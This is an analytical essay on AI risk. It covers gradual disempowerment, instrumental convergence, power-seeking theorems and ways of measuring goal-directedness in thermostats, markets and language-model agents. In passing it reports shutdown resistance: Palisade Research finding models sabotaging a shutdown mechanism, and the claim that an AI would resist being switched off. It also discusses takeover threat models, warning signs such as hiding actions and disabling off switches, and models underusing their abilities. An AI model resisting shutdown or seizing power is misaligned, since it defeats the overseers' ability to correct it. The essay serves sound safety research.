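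This rule is flawed because high volume doesn't always mean there are many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, that volume would call for selling about 2,400 more contracts.

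The price of the contract fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. The fall spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a cent. Then the Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices recovered. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the records of every trade in the contract on that day and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell. So the crash didn't require their programs to do anything new. The programs had worked well enough on ordinary days, but they couldn't absorb such a large sale. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". But prosecutors later charged a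 British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing fake orders.

The Flash Crash is a good example of automated systems producing a result that most of their owners didn't want, but it is otherwise a poor analogy for gradual disempowerment. It was over within the hour, and regulators could work out what had happened. The exchange had the authority to stop trading, and hardly anyone would have lost money by stopping. In the Production Web, by contrast, a firm that pauses loses business to its rivals. The crash also wasn't robust in Critch's sense, because it might not have happened that afternoon without that one large sale.

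### Jedlička's criticism

The five-second pause was negative feedback, a response that counteracts a disturbance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues use only positive feedback, in which each problem makes the next one worse. He thinks these scenarios treat people as onlookers and therefore remain a form of technological determinism.

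Jedlička expects people to resist AI. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. He suggests that as AI spreads, people whose income depends on it may form one political bloc and people who have lost their jobs to it another. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for instance, has stronger protections for workers than the United States. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about because they expect advanced AI. It could come before the technology and might prevent it.

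He is right that both papers contain little detail about who would fight back and how, but both include some resistance. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance and provoke their governments into more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, though mainly to argue that AI could help the state suppress them.

A better defence is that resistance has often worked because someone needed the people who resisted. The studios needed scripts, so the screenwriters were able to win limits on how studios could use AI by striking for nearly five months. If AI wrote scripts that audiences liked just as much, a strike would cost the studios very little. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Much of his evidence comes from societies that still depended on people in ways that Kulveit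 and colleagues expect AI to end.

This defence applies only once people have become dispensable. Until then, they can use their votes and labour to protect their position, and a convincing warning may persuade them to do so. But Jedlička doesn't say when resistance will be strong enough. He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that humanity's past escapes don't guarantee another. The outcome depends largely on whether people notice that they are losing influence while they can still reverse the loss.

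### Attempts to measure disempowerment

People would need criteria to recognise a loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. It represents influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that deciding which kinds matter is partly a value judgment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

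The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals rather than institutions. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to find those that could give users false beliefs, lead them to make value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered in this sense. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

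Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worrying cases, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent its messages word for word, and immediately returned for the next one. Moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes from conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the kind of people who gave ratings may have changed. The researchers don't claim to know the cause.

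In these results, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. A company that trained its assistant to earn good ratings could therefore make such conversations more common, even if nobody at the company wanted that and the assistant had no goal of gaining influence over anyone. This pressure is similar to the one Critch described, though the results can't show whether people are losing influence over governments or markets.

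## The case that AI systems will have goals of their own

An AI assistant that earns good ratings could weaken its users' judgment without aiming at anything. Many AI researchers worry more about systems that do have aims and would work around anyone who tried to stop them. They don't assume that such a system would be conscious or hostile. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that even an AI system with a harmless goal could do harm. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the argument, and he extended it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It has four steps:

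1. People will build AI systems that plan better than they do, and these systems will pursue goals.
2. Almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so a capable system's goals need not be acceptable to people.
3. A system can achieve most goals more easily if it survives, gathers resources and stops anyone from changing its goals.
4. A capable system whose goals differ from people's may therefore take control from them.

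### Why a capable system would pursue goals

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) lists the usual reasons to expect AI systems to have goals, although she criticises the argument as a whole. Goal-directed systems are likely to be worth a lot of money. Training may produce them even if nobody intends it. A system with some goals may come under pressure to make them consistent.

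Omohundro explained this pressure in a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she starts in Chicago and will pay $50 for each move to a city she likes better, three moves will cost her $150 and bring her back to Chicago. Rivals can profit from such inconsistencies, so economic competition tends to remove them. Omohundro expected that an AI system able to rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies in advance. It would then act as if it were maximising a single score, which economists call a utility function.

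Bostrom was more cautious, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit it loses little by staying inconsistent. He seems to be right, since most people have some inconsistent preferences and manage well enough. The commercial value of goal-directed systems and the effects of training are better reasons to expect AI systems to have goals.

### Intelligence without acceptable goals

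Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill is useful for any goal, so a highly intelligent system could have the sole goal of calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on a beach. He called this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph.

Bostrom argued that even a highly intelligent system might not recognise what is morally right and do it. In his view, even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could be excellent at planning without understanding them.

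The thesis covers which combinations are possible but not which are likely. A company that trains a system to book flights is more likely to get one with the goal of booking flights than one with the goal of counting sand. The argument therefore also needs a reason to expect training to go wrong.

### Means that serve most goals

Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being shut down because it can't play chess when it is off. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom found the word misleading. People have no urge to file a tax return, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most of their plans.

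Bostrom listed five means that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He called this instrumental convergence. He thought keeping present goals mattered more than survival for software, because copies of a program can carry on its work.

Even a modest goal might lead a system to gather resources without limit. Suppose a system must make exactly 32 paperclips and there is one chance in a thousand that it has miscounted. A second count might reduce that chance to one in a million, and a third to one in a billion. Each count reduces the risk by less than the last, but if counting uses up nothing the system values, it never has a reason to stop. More computers would always help it keep checking.

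In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering computers would only delay the milk, and the system's goal penalizes delay. This suggests that designers could prevent some hoarding of resources by penalizing delay and effort.

The argument also assumes that the system's goal concerns the world and that the system knows people can shut it down. In an exchange at Human Progress, one writer observes that no chess engine resists shutdown when it is about to win. A reader replies that Palisade Research found that some language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Ordinary chess engines evaluate only positions on the board, so their calculations don't include the possibility of being shut down.

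Bostrom concluded that a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. People could be threats, and they are made of matter the system could use. But a system could want power without wanting all of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. Grace makes a similar comparison with corporations, which seek power and don't exactly share human goals, but people can mostly restrain them. Both comparisons are reassuring only if AI systems also give some weight to people's welfare or remain weak enough for people to restrain.

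### A formal version

Turner, Smith, Critch and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose a cleaning robot can end up permanently in one of four states: off, in the kitchen, in the hall or in the garden. If it allows a shutdown, it ends up off, but if it stays on, it can still choose any of the other three. There are 24 ways to rank the four states without ties, and "off" comes first in six of them. A robot that chooses only by where it ends up will therefore stay on under the other 18, or three-quarters of them. With 1,000 end states, only one of which is "off", the proportion rises to 999 in 1,000.

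Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. For example, a robot might either be switched off or stay on and choose among three other end states. If the value of each end state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then on average "off" is worth 1/2 and the best of the other three is worth 3/4, so staying on gives the robot more power.

More power isn't always better, however. One of their examples amounts to a choice between a slow road to three towns and a fast road to two of them. The slow road leaves more options open, but if the driver is equally likely to want any of the three towns, the fast road is better two times in three.

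The shutdown result depends on counting every ordering of the points equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones. If the robot's designers make it 70 per cent likely that "off" is best, and each of the other three states 10 per cent likely, there is only a 30 per cent chance that the robot's goal favours staying on. The theorems concern systems that always choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe, and the shutdown result also assumes that they care about their average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent systems will seek power.

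### Gallow's criticism

To see what would follow if an agent's desires really were random, Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumed that we have no reason to expect her to prefer one possible future to another. Given any two plans, she is then equally likely to prefer either. In the robot example, the robot prefers "off" to the kitchen half the time. Another option usually ranks first overall only because "off" has three competitors.

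Gallow agrees that an agent with random desires tends to favour choices that leave more options open. He also finds that, in many decisions, such an agent is more likely to keep its desires than change them, and that it tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. But he finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, greater intelligence or better technology.

He uses a game of Russian roulette to show why options differ from survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or fire a revolver at herself with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If the game allows up to nine shots, she has ten plans, from taking the safe option immediately to firing all nine times, and nine of them begin with a shot. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably fire, although firing nine times leaves only about a one in five chance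 of survival.

Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is sensible to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, power might be useful to an AI system that still had better ways to pursue its goals than seizing it.

The roulette game shows that having more options and surviving do not always go together, but an ordinary off switch is more like the robot example, because it ends all further choices. Gallow's own result therefore gives some support to the worry about shutdown, but much less to the prediction that a system would take over the world, since a takeover would involve large risks and drawbacks that depend on the system's goals.

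Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the claim that rational agents must protect their goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue it, because it no longer has that goal. Suppose a runner takes a pill that removes her wish to finish a marathon. Afterwards she has no such wish to neglect. But if she was choosing whatever made her most likely to finish, taking the pill was a mistake when she took it. Bostrom's argument is about agents that choose this way.

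Nobody plans to build an AI system by choosing its desires at random. Gallow himself concludes that the dangers are hard to identify by reasoning alone and that researchers need to investigate which desires AI systems are likely to have.

### Goals that nobody chose

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that we should expect AI systems to have bad goals because training produces goals nobody chose. Engineers start with billions of numbers and repeatedly adjust them to improve the model's score, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that companies grow these models rather than craft them.

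Training an AI system to score well on difficult tasks strengthens whatever leads to success, including the habit of finding another way when the first is blocked. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system with enough of these habits behaves as if it wants things, whether or not it has feelings.

People who make this case compare training to evolution to explain why an AI system's goals may differ from the ones its engineers intended. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as possible. They like sweet food, which helped their ancestors survive, and they now make sweeteners without calories. In the same way, a model trained to satisfy users might come to want something that went along with their satisfaction during training. Once it had more options, it might find a way to get that thing without satisfying anyone.

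A small experiment supports part of this case. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they then moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to play competently but pursued the wrong goal. It missed the coin less often if they had put the coin elsewhere in some of the training levels.

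Training can produce the wrong goal, but developers can sometimes correct it when they know what to vary. Evolution had no one to check its results and adjust the training. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers will find every difference between the intended goal and the learned one before a system becomes too powerful to correct. They may be right, but the claim in their book's title also requires that the remaining differences be large and that the system defeat every attempt to stop it. The coin experiment is not evidence for either.

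### Drexler's services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether highly capable AI had to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future in which people use many AI services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. To design a bridge, for instance, an engineer might ask one service for designs, another to test their strength and a third to estimate their cost, and then choose a design herself. All three services could be better than any human at their tasks without any of them having the goal of getting the bridge built. Drexler thought that AI services could even speed up AI research. He accepted that people could build agents with broad, long-term goals, but denied that they needed to.

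The market has since moved towards agents. Developers sell systems that can work for hours on a programming job, deciding for themselves which files to read and what to try next. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that one of its models had stayed on a complex task for more than 30 hours. A single model can usually write software, answer letters and plan a trip, so work is also less divided between specialised services than Drexler's picture suggests.

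But part of Drexler's picture has held up. Customers still set most of these tasks, and an agent that spends eight hours repairing a program normally stops when it has finished. Companies also divide large jobs among several agents and use some to check the work of others. An agent can pursue a goal for a whole day without having any goal that outlasts the job. The picture therefore remains possible, but whether it is safe now depends on whether training for long tasks also creates more lasting goals.

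### Comparison with technology that nobody steers

Like Ellul, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people can lose control of what they have made. They disagree with him about almost everything that matters for preventing it.

| | An AI system with goals of its own | Technology that nobody steers |
|---|---|---|
| What takes control | The system | Nothing, though people lose control |
| Why correction fails | The system acts to prevent it and tries something else if blocked | Those who stop first lose out to rivals or can't manage without the technology |
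| Whether better design of one system would help | Yes, especially if that system would otherwise be the most powerful | Only a little, because others can continue as before |
| Warning sign | A system hides what it does, seeks access its task doesn't require, or disables an off switch | Owners check less and less, and firms say they would stop if their rivals did |

A treaty would remove the pressure to automate in Critch's Production Web if every firm agreed to slow down and could trust the others to do the same. A system with goals of its own might carry on and look for ways around the treaty. A perfectly reliable off switch would stop that system, but no firm in the Production Web could press it without falling behind its competitors.

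The contrast over design is less sharp than the table suggests. Making one AI system safe doesn't make its competitors' systems safe, so even someone who fears AI systems with their own goals has to worry about what other developers do.

The warning signs are also hard to use. Bostrom pointed out that a system might cooperate with people only while this served its goal, so good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. Signs of competitive pressure are easier to observe, since boards keep minutes and firms advertise fewer jobs. But each looks like ordinary business, and there may never be a moment when anyone has to raise the alarm.

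### How both could be true

Competition may lead companies to build goal-directed systems. Suppose a job has 40 steps and an AI assistant asks for approval before each one. If a busy manager takes 15 minutes to reply each time, the approvals add ten hours. A rival whose agent doesn't ask can deliver the work the next morning. The first firm then has the same reason to stop requiring approval as the boards in Critch's story had to stop meeting. The essayist Gwern Branwen similarly predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves would outcompete those that only advise.

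If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training, the AI systems that these firms train to finish long jobs without help are also the most likely to acquire goals of their own, even if none of the firms wants that. In that case, the race between the firms, which nobody controls, could produce an agent that people have to stop.

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, sees no good evidence that future language models will endanger humanity by themselves if nobody directs them towards a large-scale task. But he worries that people will turn them into agents for large projects, and that competition will push people to automate economic decisions.

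Competition could also make it easier for a system to gain power. If companies and governments had already given it control of their accounts, factories and communications to keep up with their rivals, it would have much less left to take. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, separate the question of whether AI systems would seek power from the question of whether they could obtain it. Competition bears on the second question, where sceptics often find it hard to imagine how a program would obtain power against the will of everyone who could unplug it.

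## How to tell whether a system has a goal

People who fear an AI system with its own goals and people who fear a technology that nobody steers disagree first about which things have goals. Haff thought the technosphere was trying to survive, while Critch preferred not to call the Production Web an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues would look for a system that regulates its behavior by its own norm, but an outsider can't see a norm directly. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore proposed tests based on what a system does or would do, and these tests sometimes give different results for the same system.

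### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can predict what a thing will do in three ways. From the physical stance, they apply the laws of physics to its present state. From the design stance, they assume that it will work as its maker intended, so they don't need to open an alarm clock to predict that it will ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, they work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its circuits or code during the game, so only the intentional stance is practical. For example, she can expect the program to protect its queen.

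In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett held that anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict by assuming it has beliefs and desires really does have them. He saw that this definition might include too much. One could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but this tells us nothing new about lecterns. A system therefore passes Dennett's test only if we can predict it better by assuming a goal than by simpler means. He saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a person, only a long series of systems that need increasingly rich descriptions.

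### Whether the system would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. This distinguishes systems that have a goal from things that happen to serve one. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits the definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become less sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it doesn't fit the definition, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

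The main example is a mouse on ice. It can choose to go left or right, but one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If someone makes the ice more slippery, so that the mouse slips three times in four, the two probabilities swap, and choosing left becomes the better way to end up on the right. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to left once it has had time to learn about the ice. If it still keeps choosing right, it probably has a habit rather than a goal.

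The same test can show whether a system is influencing people deliberately or only as a side effect. Some researchers worried that video recommendation programs push viewers towards extreme opinions because viewers with extreme opinions are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding such a program for the clicks that a model of the viewer predicts, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If viewers' opinions responded differently to the videos, those records would differ, which would change the model and, in turn, the program's recommendations. So by their test, the program would still be trying to influence opinions.

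The thermostat is a borderline case. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. So the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have wired it the other way if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about most programs trained by trial and error. The training process would have produced a different program in a different environment, but the finished program generally can't adapt.

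### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, used Dennett's idea to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, which neither Dennett nor Kenton and colleagues did. They start with a candidate goal and imagine a system for every possible degree of skill at pursuing it, each otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. They then find the degree of skill that best predicts the real system's behaviour. The score is how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

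Suppose that a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each equally often, and goes towards it with probability p. One can measure the error of a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Someone who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of one half, which costs 1 bit per choice. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese, and has the right estimate of its skill, does better, and the difference is

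score = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the prediction is never wrong and the score is 1 bit. If it goes there three times in four, the average cost is ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2, or about 0.81 bits, so the score is about 0.19. If it chooses at random, the score is 0. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which make every score about 0.69 times as large.)

Even a seemingly low score of 0.19, for a mouse that usually succeeds, adds up to nearly 4 bits of evidence over twenty choices. The mouse's behaviour would then typically be about 14 times as probable if it wanted the cheese, with that degree of skill, as if it moved at random.

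Oddly, the measure also gives 1 bit to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because this is just as unlikely by accident, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give that score a minus sign. Easy goals score lower than hard ones. In a small simulated world, a program that headed for a single square scored 37.8, while one that could succeed by reaching any of four squares scored 18.9, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded.

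The result also depends heavily on which goals one considers. Any perfectly regular system gets the highest score if doing exactly what it does counts as a possible goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goals by the text it produces, and look instead for goals that concern its surroundings. Their method also requires trying out different ways of behaving in those surroundings, so records of a system's past behavior aren't enough.

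### When a group has goals

Groups raise a further problem, because their members already have goals. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), counted something as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. A group meets these conditions only if its judgments and aims fit together reasonably well, which is harder than it sounds. For example, the directors of a bus company might vote on a night service, having agreed to run it only if enough people would use it and the company can afford it.

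| | Would enough people use it? | Can the company afford it? | Should it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Carla** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects what follows from them. The company could avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and accepting the result, but it would then run a bus that two of its three directors oppose. List and Pettit concluded from such cases that a group can't always adopt the majority view on every question and stay consistent. Some groups therefore have judgments of their own, and it makes sense to treat them as agents, even though they act only through their members.

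A company or a court can pass this test because it has rules for reaching decisions and correcting contradictions. A crowd at a bus stop has no such rules, even if everyone in it wants the same bus.

### Where the verdicts conflict

A market is a harder case than the crowd. Economists can show that, under ideal conditions, buyers and sellers make exactly the trades that produce the greatest total gain, so one could predict the trades quite well by pretending that the market aims at that total. But suppose a sack of coal is worth £10 to a household and costs the merchant £8 to supply, and then someone discovers that its smoke does £5 of damage to the neighbours. A system that aimed at the greatest total gain would stop this sale, because it leaves people £3 worse off overall. The household and the merchant will carry on trading unless somebody taxes or forbids the coal. Saying that the market's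 goal covers only the gains of buyers and sellers would predict nothing that we couldn't work out from their own aims.

The table applies the four tests to a thermostat, a market, the technosphere and a language-model agent (a language model that can carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser). Most of the verdicts are judgments rather than experimental results.

| | Dennett: does assuming beliefs and desires predict best? | Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | MacDermott and colleagues: does a goal predict better than chance? | List and Pettit: does it form consistent judgments and aims and act on them? |
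|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | Hardly. "It switches on below 20°C" predicts just as well | No, unless one includes its designers | Yes. It always switches the right way, which earns 1 bit per choice | Barely. It registers the temperature and acts on a setting, but has almost nothing to keep consistent |
| **Market** | No. The traders' own aims predict more | The traders would, but the market doesn't respond to the smoke | Perhaps, under ideal conditions, for the total gain from trade | No. Traders have no procedure for reaching a common judgment |
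| **Technosphere** | No. People's plans predict better what they will repair or abandon | Doubtful. Energy use has kept rising since people learned that burning fuel endangers it | Unknown. There is only one, and nobody can try out alternatives | No. Its people have no common procedure for making decisions |
| **Language-model agent** | Yes, during a task. Its instructions are usually the best guide to what it will do next | Often, if it finds out about the change during the task, though its trained parameters stay the same | Yes, in simple tests of the goal it was given | Roughly, though its judgments can change with the wording of a question |

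The thermostat gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure but fails the test that Kenton and colleagues use. This is partly because MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with a random guess, whereas Dennett compared it with the best alternative explanation. The rule "it switches on below 20°C" predicts the thermostat perfectly, so assuming a goal improves prediction by 1 bit over guessing but doesn't improve on the rule. A thermostat wired to a cooler would still score 1 bit, because it would make the room's temperature worse every time.

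The technosphere does badly on every test that anyone can apply to it. People did respond to the danger of burning fuel by building wind farms and solar plants, which Haff's defenders could cite in reply. But they did so because governments and customers wanted them to, as one would again predict from people's aims alone.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Most of these conflicts come from choices made before the test begins, which is why Abel and colleagues hold that agency depends on a frame of reference. In an example they take from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The tester must also decide which changes count as adapting. If any change in what the thermostat does counts, it adapts whenever it switches on, but if only a change in its rule counts, it doesn't. A system that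 includes the designers can adapt even in the second sense, because they can change the rule. Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables the model includes.

Behaviour alone can't settle which goal a system has. A system that wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behaviour is compatible with having no goal. Ruling this out requires a further principle, such as preferring the goal that is most useful for predicting what the system does.

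Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. They propose an objective minimum instead, that a system can be an agent only if its own earlier activity changes the rules by which it processes information. No ordinary thermostat meets this condition. But they put the on/off thermostat in the lowest of their three classes and the "bang-bang" thermostat, usually another name for the same device, in the middle one. The device fails their condition in either class, but the slip suggests that even on an objective scale, a system's place depends on how someone chooses to describe it.

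*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It first argues that it is hard to say exactly what a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want it now or later. An observer could tell some of these apart by swapping the cheese for bread, but finer distinctions would always remain.

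A system's behavior is harder to predict when other agents are involved. Suppose two mice compete for one piece of cheese and the second sees the first walk away from it. The first mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To predict what the second mouse will do, we have to know what it thinks about the first, which may depend on what the first thinks about the second. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues' method avoids this by treating everything except the system under study as part of its surroundings.

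Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They concluded that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no common trace. The test was demanding, though, because the program had only the raw parameters to work from. A researcher who also observes a network's internal activity as it runs has more evidence.

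They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness reflects how well a model fits a system, not a hidden property of the system. They accept that such measurements can still be useful, but for safety they would rather watch how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the systems want.

Some answers are still better than others. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 155 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, but someone who chooses to measure relative to the ground and answers 5 is wrong. Dennett made a similar point with a story about Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics. When a woman's husband telephones to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner, a human observer can predict from the call that a car will soon arrive with two people in it. The Martians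 can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but they would be astonished that the human needed only the call. Dennett thought they would be missing a pattern that really exists.

We can therefore test a supposed goal by checking whether it predicts a system's response to interference better than the strongest rival description does. If we replace the heater, we can still predict what the thermostat will do from its rule, but not from its supposed goal of keeping the room warm. If we discover that smoke is harmful, we can predict continued sales from the traders' aims, but not from the market's supposed goal. To support Haff's claim, we would need a case in which people did something for the technosphere's survival that we couldn't have expected from their own reasons. For a language-model agent, the goal is the better predictor. If a website refuses the agent's first attempt to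 book a flight, anyone can predict that it will probably try another way to book, but nobody could work this out from its billions of parameters.

Predicting a system's behaviour doesn't always reveal its goal, because two goals may predict the same behaviour until conditions change. The program that had learned to run to the end of a video game level seemed to want the coin as long as the coin was at the end. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this weakness, since it covers only the conditions in which they observe a system. Predicting how an AI system will respond to a shutdown attempt therefore requires evidence from similar attempts, because the system's score on ordinary tasks may not indicate how it will respond.

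### Tests on language models

An agent may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

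A model scores two-thirds if it builds a tower 17 cm high when random choices would produce one of 15 cm and full use of its abilities would produce one of 18 cm. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm high, a model that measures each once will misjudge which is taller about a third of the time. If it measures each sixteen times and averages the results, it will be wrong about 4 per cent of the time. In other tasks, the model had to plan or build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random errors and passages from Wikipedia interrupted its work.

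Everitt and colleagues measured what each model could do by testing it on the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in those tests.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. Most of them didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when finding a block's height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for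 it" helped, but the models still did less than they were capable of.

The models ranked in roughly the same order in all the tasks, which is some evidence that the tests measured a stable trait. But they tested only the goal in the instructions. Developers may also train a model to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those aims very well. A model with a low score may therefore still have goals, and a high score doesn't show that a model has any goals beyond its task.

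A more recent experiment looked at a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to find its way through grids with walls. It saw the whole grid and moved one square at a time. On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of its moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. It did about as well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, so it wasn't just habitually moving in one direction.

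A useless key did distract the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. This is a small example of how training can give a model a tendency that competes with its instructions.

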